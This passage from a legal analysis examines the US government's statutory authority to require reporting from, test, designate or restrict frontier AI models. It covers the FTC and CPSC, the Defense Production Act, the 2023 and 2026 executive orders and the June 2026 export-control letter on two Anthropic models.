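Section 6(b) fits a designation better. It lets the FTC order companies, "or any class of them", to file reports and answer written questions about their business, conduct and practices. In September 2025 the FTC used it to ask seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, how they test companion chatbots for possible harm to children. Nothing in the section would prevent the FTC from sending the same kind of order to every company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. That would create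 a category based on training compute and attach a duty to it without a new statute.

That duty would be limited to providing information. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's power to demand special reports if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is relevant. The FTC could ask what a developer's safety tests found, but it could not use section 6(b) to make the developer run new tests or delay a release. The Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more companies, but the FTC might not reach that threshold because few developers train models this large.

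Section 6(g) lets the FTC "classify corporations", which describes a designation almost exactly, and a creative lawyer could argue that the FTC may put AI developers in a class of their own. But the Act attaches no consequence to the classification, whereas Congress spelled out what follows when regulators designate a large financial company. To give a class of AI developers binding duties, the FTC would need the other half of section 6(g), the rulemaking power that Brown rejected. Even if the 1973 decision is right and Brown is wrong, the FTC would have to explain why releasing a powerful model without approval is an unfair method of *competition*.

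Section 18 of the Act, which Congress added in 1975, is a firmer basis for binding rules. It lets the FTC "define with specificity" acts that are unfair or deceptive and add requirements to prevent them. The FTC could perhaps define it as deceptive to sell a model as safety-tested without keeping records of the tests. But it would have to show that the practice is widespread and follow a demanding procedure. Orrick's *FTC revises three rules to conform with federal court decisions* (2026) reports that an appeals court struck down the FTC's 2024 changes to its rule on subscription offers because the FTC had not issued a preliminary regulatory analysis. Another court threw out a rule on car sales because the FTC had skipped an advance notice that its own regulations required.

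The FTC could not realistically use section 18 for the licensing order. Requiring developers to get approval before releasing any large model would treat every unapproved release as unfair, even if the model harms nobody. A court would probably decide that this raises a major question, and the FTC would have to rely on a 1975 statute about dishonest and abusive sales practices to answer it.

### The Consumer Product Safety Commission

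The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has stronger powers over goods than the FTC does. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, it can set safety standards, order recalls and ban a product that no feasible standard would make safe enough. Manufacturers must also tell the agency about defects that could create a substantial hazard. If a frontier model were a "consumer product", the CPSC could impose substantial duties on its developer.

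The Act defines a consumer product as an "article", or a component of one, that a company makes or distributes for consumers to buy or use. Robot vacuum cleaners and talking dolls qualify. A chatbot on a website is more doubtful, because "article" in ordinary English suggests an object, and Congress wrote the Act for things like ladders and cribs. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product-liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, treating its app as a product for claims about the app's design. That decision might encourage the CPSC, but the judge applied state law and did not interpret the word "article".

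The definition also excludes articles that consumers do not customarily buy or use. A developer that offered its most dangerous model only to selected businesses would therefore have a good argument that the Act does not apply, and officials often worry most about such models.

The CPSC's standards and bans also have to address a risk of injury, which the Act defines as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. A chatbot that gives children dangerous medical advice creates such a risk. A model that helps a criminal break into a bank's computers mostly causes financial loss, which the definition doesn't cover. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill many people, but under *West Virginia* the CPSC would struggle to argue that a law about hazards in consumer goods covers what terrorists do with them, especially in a field where it has no particular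 expertise.

Even for a product that clearly qualifies, the Act has no general licensing system. A standard sets how a product must perform or what warnings it must carry. Manufacturers certify that they have met the standard and then sell the product without asking the CPSC for permission. For children's products, an outside laboratory must test the product before the manufacturer certifies it. The CPSC could set a standard for talking dolls that required the AI model inside to refuse certain requests. The standard would apply because the model was part of a doll, so it would not apply to the same model in office software.

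## Two executive orders: the 2023 compute threshold and the 2026 voluntary framework

Presidents Biden and Trump have each issued an executive order that creates a category for the most capable AI models. Biden's order of October 2023, Executive Order 14110, defined the category by training compute and directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their models. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 uses a classified test of a model's cybersecurity capabilities, and participation is voluntary for developers. Neither order requires developers to obtain a license, as the hypothetical licensing order would.

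### The 10^26 threshold

Biden's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", roughly general-purpose models that could help someone do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so the order used training compute as an interim measure. The reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

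Developers can estimate training compute in advance. They multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from), and then multiply by six. Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training process corrects it. A model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens, would need:

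6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This model would be just over the threshold. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens instead, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would have nothing to report, though the two models would probably be almost equally capable. Such a threshold is useful because a company can work out whether the rule applies before it spends any money on training.

### What developers would have reported

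In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, proposed a rule to carry out the order. According to the law firm Steptoe (2024), a US company would have had to tell BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned for the next six months. It would also have had to report acquiring any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, a cluster at that limit could train the example model in about 12 days.

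BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The questions would have covered how the company was training the model, who possessed its weights and how the company protected them from theft. BIS would also have asked for the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, points out that BIS could have asked about other topics, and that a company that refused to answer would have risked civil and criminal penalties.

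But BIS could only have collected information. Steptoe notes that the rule gave it no power to require any particular safety measure. A developer that ran no red-team tests would have had no results to send. The rule was therefore similar to the hypothetical reporting duty, which seemed likely to avoid the major questions doctrine.

### The survey power in the Defense Production Act

The rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to help industry supply the Korean War. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, explains its main parts. Title I lets the President require companies to put certain contracts ahead of other work, and Title III lets the government pay to expand production. Title VII contains other powers, including section 705, which BIS used.

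Section 705 lets the President require reports and inspect records and property as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act. It also lets him collect information for studies of whether US industry can support "the national defense". Congress has widened that term's definition over the years, and it now includes homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, whether "physical or cyber-based".

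The US government has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994. The 2024 rule would have created a permanent duty to report.

### Does the Act cover safety reports?

Several Republican politicians said that Biden had misused the Act, and the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation told BIS that an emergency statute should not apply outside emergencies. Mehra makes this argument most fully. She reads the discretion in section 705 as limited to the purpose of the whole Act, ensuring that the country can get the goods it needs for its defence. Because AI is not in short supply, in her view the government was seeking knowledge about models rather than securing a supply, and she thinks it wanted that knowledge mainly to prepare future regulation. She also notes that the order referred to discrimination,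 disinformation and lost jobs, which have little to do with defence.

Bullock replies that nothing in the Act limits industry surveys to a single occasion or to weapons factories. Presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes for decades, including to supply California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS also gave a defence reason for the rule: it expected the armed forces to build these models into military equipment and cybersecurity software, so it wanted to know whether the models were safe and reliable.

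Bullock has the better argument about the text. Section 705 lists industry studies as a separate purpose, which undercuts Mehra's claim that information must serve the administration of the Act. The passages she quotes about discrimination and jobs come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy, while the proposed rule's questions were about cybersecurity, model weights and dangerous capabilities.

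Still, the Act would not cover every safety question. An army that wants to use a model needs to know whether an enemy can trick it, so test results for that weakness are information about what the industry can supply. A question about whether a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice would be much harder to connect to defence. The open-ended list would have let BIS ask such a question, but a developer could have objected to it without attacking the whole rule.

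BIS proposed the rule about ten weeks after *Loper Bright*, so a judge reviewing the rule would have decided independently what "national defense" covers. Within the judge's definition, the words "in his discretion" would have given the government some freedom to choose which questions to ask.

Mehra also thinks a court might have found a major question. She argues that compliance could have delayed new products, and cites 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024 as a sign that Congress had not yet dealt with the subject. Those bills are evidence that AI is politically important, but not that answering a questionnaire is an extraordinary burden.

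Her own proposals also weaken the objection. She accepts that a President could use the Act to make developers disclose security weaknesses if the order addressed specific foreign threats, so she objects mostly to Biden's reasons rather than to compulsory disclosure. She also suggests that a President could require developers to test and train their models to counter hostile uses. That goes further than the 2024 rule, and section 705 would not support the training requirement, because it only authorizes the President to obtain information.

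No court had to choose between these views. The developers were best placed to sue, and Bullock found that none of the leading laboratories that commented on the rule opposed mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of every quarter, and OpenAI wanted limits on how the government could use the information.

### What happened to the order and the rule

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Lewis Brisbois, *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, 2026). BIS had not yet finalized its proposed rule, so the rule was not binding. BIS had used its survey power on AI developers only once under the order, sending a questionnaire to selected companies in January 2024.

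The government has continued to use the Defense Production Act since the order ended. Trump invoked it on October 22, 2026, to offer financial support for oil projects, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. In November, Newsroom America carried a Department of War announcement that BIS would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to additive manufacturing (3D printing). Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic.

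A later administration could therefore propose the reporting rule again without asking Congress for a new power. But Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act. It let the Act lapse in September 1990, and Mehra notes that the Act was not in effect during the Gulf War. A reporting rule for AI would lose its legal basis if the Act lapsed again.

### Section 3 of the 2026 order

Trump's 2026 order followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review mandatory. A later draft asked for 90 days of access to each model, and the final version cut this to 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes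 David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcoming the change because companies could complete the review without delaying a release.

Section 3 contains the main provisions, and the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* reproduces it in full. It gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

They had to develop a classified benchmark for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects military networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials. The wording does not make clear whether the director sets the threshold, designates individual models, or does both.

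The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

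This category reflects the danger more closely than a compute threshold does, because the government tests what the model can do. It is also narrower, since a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing biological viruses would not qualify. A developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be covered, because the test is secret. Sacks said the framework was meant only for models that are a large step forward in cyber capability, but the order does not include that limit.

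Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the source of a licensing power, which an executive order could not have supplied anyway, but the clause does not forbid licensing under another law. Section 5 adds that the order does not affect any authority that a statute gives an agency, so the Commerce Department kept all its powers over exports.

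Developers could not enforce the clause in court either, because section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights against the government. If the NSA kept a model for 40 days, the developer could complain or withdraw but could not sue for breach of the order.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework at about the time the order required. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on August 3 that a White House official had confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details. The next day, officials discussed it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

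Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House did not announce any agreements. The White House has not told the public which models the framework covers, what the threshold is or who the trusted partners are.

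A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have already seen the rules, and notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked, among other things, whether it stops developers from sharing their models with foreign governments.

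Secrecy is easier to defend while the scheme is voluntary. If an agency should have published a rule but didn't, the Administrative Procedure Act generally prevents it from enforcing that rule against someone who had no actual notice of it. Properly classified material is an exception, but a developer facing penalties under a secret threshold would still have a strong complaint that it could not know what the law required. That complaint is much weaker if the developer is free to leave the scheme.

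On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a separate accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Officials met the signatories again on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to establish minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

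### Is the framework really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now licenses frontier models in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, cutting off public access to them. On June 26 OpenAI announced that it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wider launch. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, says OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic.

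The order does not penalize a developer for staying out of the voluntary framework. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expect that such a developer might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. Companies that sell to the government therefore have good reason to participate.

The think tank is right that this pressure can produce much the same result as a licence. Its claim that the export controls are a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c) is less convincing, because the clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and Commerce relied on a different law. The controls may, however, contradict the administration's promise to avoid heavy regulation.

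A developer that agrees to wait also leaves a court with little to review. It might later claim coercion, but it would have to prove that the officials' request was an order. If the developer refuses and the government then restricts its model, it can challenge the restriction, and calling the earlier review voluntary would not help the government show that a statute authorizes the restriction.

### Asking, requiring and forbidding

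The government needs little statutory authority to test a model with the developer's consent. The NSA can examine the model and form an opinion about it, as a university laboratory could. The agency needs money from Congress and a statutory mission that covers the work, but no power to compel anyone. Designation alone changes nobody's legal rights, so the major questions doctrine would hardly apply.

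Agreements among developers are riskier, because competitors who agree to delay their releases might break antitrust law. The Defense Production Act can protect some voluntary agreements that serve national defence, so even a voluntary scheme may sometimes need statutory protection.

Compulsory reporting needs a statute because the government penalizes companies that refuse. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act probably provides enough authority if the questions concern what the industry can contribute to national defence. The Federal Trade Commission can also ask about business practices under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Both powers are broad, and agencies have long used them to collect information from companies.

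Compulsory access to a model is a harder case. Suppose a future President required every developer of a covered frontier model to let the NSA test it for 30 days. The government could argue that a model's weights are "property", which section 705 allows it to inspect. The developer would reply that the word appears beside books, records and premises, in a section about information, and does not allow officials to run experiments on a product. Even if the government won, a power to inspect the model would not oblige the developer to delay its release until the tests were over.

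A ban on release needs much more legal authority, and the Defense Production Act is a poor source for it. Title I lets the President allocate materials and services to promote national defence. But he can use it to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution. A frontier model is not scarce in that sense, because a developer can give the army a copy and still sell access to everyone else.

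The licensing order would also have the opposite aim from Title I, which helps the government get products it needs. A court would probably find that the Act does not clearly authorize a ban on unapproved releases. The President might have a better case for reserving scarce AI chips for the military, but that would not give him the power to decide which models are safe enough to release.

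## The June 2026 export-control letter on two named models

The Commerce Department can require a licence before companies send certain goods, software and technology abroad. In a letter on June 12, 2026, it used that power on two named AI models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. Export-control law gives fairly good support for requiring a licence to send a model's weights abroad, but much weaker support for the letter's main effect, which was to stop foreigners from using the models online.

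### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had safeguards that limited its use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a smaller group of customers.

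Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told the government that Fable's safeguards could fail. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor weaknesses that other public models could also find. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official said the government turned to export controls after failing to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

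Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It was an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for stated exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and does not publish them. This one required a licence before Anthropic sent either model abroad or released it to a "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a member of certain protected groups, so it included some Anthropic staff in the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement was to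 last until Commerce sent another letter changing or ending it.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access during an evaluation.

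On June 26 Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter let Anthropic provide the model without a licence to its own foreign employees, and to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained fully restricted.

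A third letter, dated June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on the release of current and future models. Commerce could restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

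The promises go well beyond exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the letter, lets Commerce attach conditions to an export licence but gives it no general power over how a company releases a product to Americans. Commerce obtained a promise about such releases without having to show that it had the authority to order them restricted.

### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations as the first letter's two legal grounds. BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, administers the regulations under the Act.

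Section 4817 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the President to lead a process in which several departments identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are "essential to the national security". Commerce must then control exports of the technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets up that process. It can use interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required for export".

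Much of this helps the government, because Congress was thinking about new technologies, named the department in charge, and described the kind of letter that Lutnick sent. The wording is also close to the invented clause on technologies that "the Secretary finds essential to national security", except that here the Secretary cannot make the finding alone.

The text lets Commerce impose an interim control before it writes a full regulation, but only on technology that the process has already identified. That process must take into account how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would work. It must also "include a notice and comment period".

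On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed these steps and, if not, what authority he had to skip them (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The government could cite a November 2018 notice in which Commerce invited public comments on emerging technologies and listed artificial intelligence as a candidate. But Commerce was asking how to identify such technologies, so a court could well find that the notice did not identify any. If the government has no better record, its first ground fails whatever the court decides about online access.

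The second ground does not depend on this process. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to its rules if there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will get or use the item. Its weakness is instead that it covers only certain countries.

### Is a model "technology"?

The Act allows controls on an "item", which means "a commodity, software, or technology". Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

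| Target of the control | Is it technology? | Does an ordinary user receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Probably | No, they stay on the developer's computers |
| A particular answer | Sometimes | Yes |
| Use of the running model | Doubtful, since it looks like a service | The user gets answers, but not the model |

Weights are the easiest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations on the list of controlled items, but left out weights that a developer had published. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

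The June letter applied to the models themselves. Mayer Brown says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a whole model as controlled technology. The regulations' definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, so the word is poor evidence that the definition covers AI. The firm also objects that the letter did not specify which item the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

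Commerce could avoid that objection by calling a model software. That would be enough for section 744.22(b), which covers any item, and for the part of the Act about sending items abroad. But section 4817 covers only technology, and the Act's rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States covers only "technology or source code". Weights are not source code, which means the instructions that programmers write. To justify everything in the letter, Commerce would have to show that the model is technology.

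Rozenshtein's more inventive argument is that an answer might itself be technology if it contains information that someone needs to operate a controlled cyberattack tool, and the user has plainly received the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter did not mention answers or name any controlled tool. The letter also covered every foreign user, including one who only wanted help with a contract. To defend a ban that wide, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

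### Is using a model an "export"?

The Act defines two kinds of export. The first is the "shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", including sending or taking it out "in any manner". The second is the release or transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export, because the law treats giving technology to a French engineer in Ohio as sending it to France.

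When a customer abroad queries a model, the model runs on someone else's computer and the customer receives only the answer. Commerce's statements suggest that this is not an export. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is therefore not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

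According to Mayer Brown, BIS had also concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Many companies relied on the opinions, and all three were still on the BIS website when the firm wrote on June 30. They would not bind a court, but a court would give them some *Skidmore* respect because they are consistent, which favours the developers here. Congress also defined "export" in 2018, after all three opinions, and did not mention remote access.

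The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not give BIS that power. That inference is weaker than the one from the advisory opinions, because a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

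The government's best answer is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions so that it picks up some of the other model's abilities. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek in China, do this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of what makes a model valuable, Commerce could argue that access gradually gives the technology away. It could add that the Act directs the President to stop unauthorized technology transfers to foreign persons, and to apply controls "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction".

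This argument has some force against a laboratory that sends millions of automated questions, but very little against an employee in Toronto who asks a few dozen a day and doesn't train a model. Harvard Law Review compares the situation to object code, where the regulations also don't treat the mere possibility of laborious reconstruction as a release. The instruction to ignore the nature of the transaction applies only to an "export, reexport, or in-country transfer", so it doesn't determine whether one has occurred.

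Commerce might also point to Treasury sanctions, which already stop American companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But those sanctions rest on IEEPA, which is not limited to exports.

On the best reading, Anthropic would export the model by sending the weights to a data centre abroad or giving them to a foreign engineer on its staff, but not by answering a foreign customer's questions. A letter limited to weights would have had a good chance of being upheld in court, but it would have left almost every customer's access unchanged. Rozenshtein points out that it might also have kept some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem away from the weights.

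### The limit borrowed from IEEPA

Even if access is an export, the Berman Amendment's exception for informational materials may protect it. Harvard Law Review treats the amendment as a limit on IEEPA that the export regulations lack, but the 2018 Act applies most of that limit to export controls too. Section 4813(b), in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), bars Commerce from using the Act to control any item that IEEPA's exceptions protect, unless the President has made certain determinations about donations. Section 4817 repeats this restriction on Commerce for emerging technologies.

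The amendment's exception for items already under export control would probably not help Commerce. Mythos and Fable were under no export restriction before June 12, and the department could hardly cite the letter as the earlier control. A developer would still have to persuade a court that a model or its use is informational material, using the same arguments it would make under IEEPA.

The regulations have a related exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. The exception would suit Fable better than Mythos, because few customers could use Mythos. But Anthropic had let the public use Fable without distributing the model itself, so the defence works only if using a model counts as receiving it, and Anthropic would otherwise deny that it does.

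### A rule about some countries, a licence for all

Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person in the world. A British hospital therefore faced the same restriction as a Chinese spy agency.

The government could rely on the word "diversion". Export controls have always had to deal with buyers in friendly countries who pass goods on to hostile ones, and a login is easier to pass on than chips. If Anthropic could not tell where its users came from, a licence requirement for China alone might have achieved nothing. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions against all foreigners, whatever their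 country or purpose.

The text also weakens the government's case. Section 744.22(b) allows a licence requirement for "specific" exports, and a requirement for all exports to everyone is hard to call specific, unless naming two models is enough. Section 4817 doesn't list countries, but it requires Commerce, when deciding how strict a control should be, to consider which countries already face restrictions, and who might use the technology and how. The June 26 exemption is also a problem for the government, because it shows that Commerce could tell safer users from riskier ones two weeks after the letter. Commerce could reply that it needed those two weeks, but that would be a better defence of a temporary ban than of a permanent one.

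The government might have used a third provision, section 4813(a)(15) of the Act, which requires Commerce to set up ways of informing a person "individually by specific notice" that a licence is required to export. It mentions no country or end use. The House members asked whether Lutnick was relying on it. Doing so would solve the geographical problem, but there would still have to be an export.

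### The letter as a major question

The signs of a major question are more mixed here than for the hypothetical licensing order. The 2018 Act is recent, and Congress wrote it with emerging technologies in mind. BIS has spent decades judging what foreign armies and spies could do with American products. The Act's statement of policy lists disruption of critical infrastructure among the dangers export controls should address, which closely matches the fear about these models.

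The novelty and breadth of the claim support the opposite conclusion. The letter covered two products from one company for less than three weeks, but *West Virginia* also requires a court to ask how far the agency's theory would go. If using software online is an export, Commerce could require a licence for the foreign customers of much of the American software industry. Mayer Brown warns that any company selling AI tools over the cloud could face the same treatment. A court would also notice that BIS had told companies for years that using software online was not an export, and that Congress was still debating whether to give BIS this power.

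The government would argue that the shutdown for American customers was a side effect, since the letter restricted only foreigners and Anthropic chose how to comply. Developers would cite the official's remarks to Axios that the administration had wanted the release paused and that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences. Those remarks sound like a decision about whether anyone should have the model yet, which export-control law does not authorize Commerce to make.

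After the tariff ruling, a court might not apply the major questions doctrine to a statute so closely tied to foreign affairs. If it did, section 4817 would probably count as clear authorization to control the weights of a properly identified model, and it comes closer to clear authorization than anything in IEEPA or the Defense Production Act. But nothing in the Export Control Reform Act clearly authorizes control over online use, so the government would lose on that part of the letter. It would probably lose on that part under ordinary interpretation too.

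### Review without the Administrative Procedure Act

A developer with the better argument might still find it hard to win, because Congress removed most of the usual means of challenging an agency in court. Under section 4821(a) of the Act, the functions Commerce exercises "shall not be subject to" most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* shows the same wording in March 2026.

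The exclusion covers section 553, on notice and comment, and sections 701 to 706, on judicial review. The APA therefore does not require Commerce to take comments on export rules. A court also cannot hear an APA claim that the letter was arbitrary because, for example, Commerce left other companies' similar models alone. But the exclusion does not cancel the comment period in section 4817, a separate requirement in the export-control statute.

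It also raises a question about *Loper Bright*, because Roberts based that decision on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply here. The government could argue that judges may still defer to Commerce on what "export" means. That argument would probably fail, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* outright and Roberts also relied on the older principle that courts decide questions of law. But a lower court would have to reject it without relying on section 706, the text that settled the matter in *Loper Bright*.

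A developer can still bring two main kinds of challenge. It can claim that the government violated the Constitution, for instance by punishing the developer for its opinions. It can also ask a judge to stop an official from acting *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the official's legal powers. Courts accepted *ultra vires* suits long before the APA existed.

How strictly a court should review an *ultra vires* claim is disputed. The ACLU of D.C. (2025) argues in a friend-of-the-court brief in another case that the judge should normally ask only whether the law authorized the action, and that the much tougher test from *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958) applies only where a statute limits judicial review. Under that test, the challenger must show, roughly, that the agency broke a clear and specific command. The Supreme Court in 2025 compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American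 football.

The government would say that section 4821 limits review, so the tougher test applies. A developer would answer that the section only makes parts of the APA inapplicable and does not bar a court from hearing the case. The choice of test could decide which of the developer's arguments succeed. The argument that online use is not an export depends on the best reading of a contested word, and might fail under the tougher test. The argument about the missing identification process would be more likely to succeed, because the text makes that process a condition of any control under section 4817. The argument based on the ban on controlling informational materials would also be stronger, at least if a court agreed that a model clearly falls into that category.

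A developer could also ignore the letter and defend itself when the government enforced it. Commerce can impose a civil penalty only after a formal hearing, one of the few places where the Act keeps the APA's procedures. But each violation can cost $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is more, and a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison. These penalties help explain why Anthropic complied within hours.

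### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only lawsuit to challenge the letter came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. It had built its product around Fable 5. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told reporters that the government could do the same to another company such as OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

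Legion probably had standing even though the letter was not addressed to it, because its Canadian developers lost access under the letter and Anthropic had said it would restore access if it could. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) summarizes Legion's claims that the letter's directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the APA. Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and to block it in the meantime.

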